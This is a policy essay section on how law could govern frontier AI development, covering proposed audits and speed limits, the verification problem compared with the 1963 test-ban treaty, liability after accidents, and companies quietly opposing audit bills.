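### Law

A law binds even companies that would never withdraw out of modesty, and a government can enforce it without deciding which company is the careful one. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that American legislation include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting federal law to mainly set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with safety law. A court would then judge how careful a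 company was after an accident, which is useful for ordinary harms but too late for a catastrophe.

Any limit on the speed of AI development has to restrict something inspectors can observe. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre training a stronger model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Inspectors would therefore need access inside the companies, and a treaty with China would require the same kind of access there.

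Companies may also support regulation in public and oppose particular laws in private. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in several states that would have required outside audits. Even a company that sincerely wants regulation may ask for the tests it already passes, because it thinks those tests matter most. Legislators who hear only from developers could write into law a definition of safety that favors one company.
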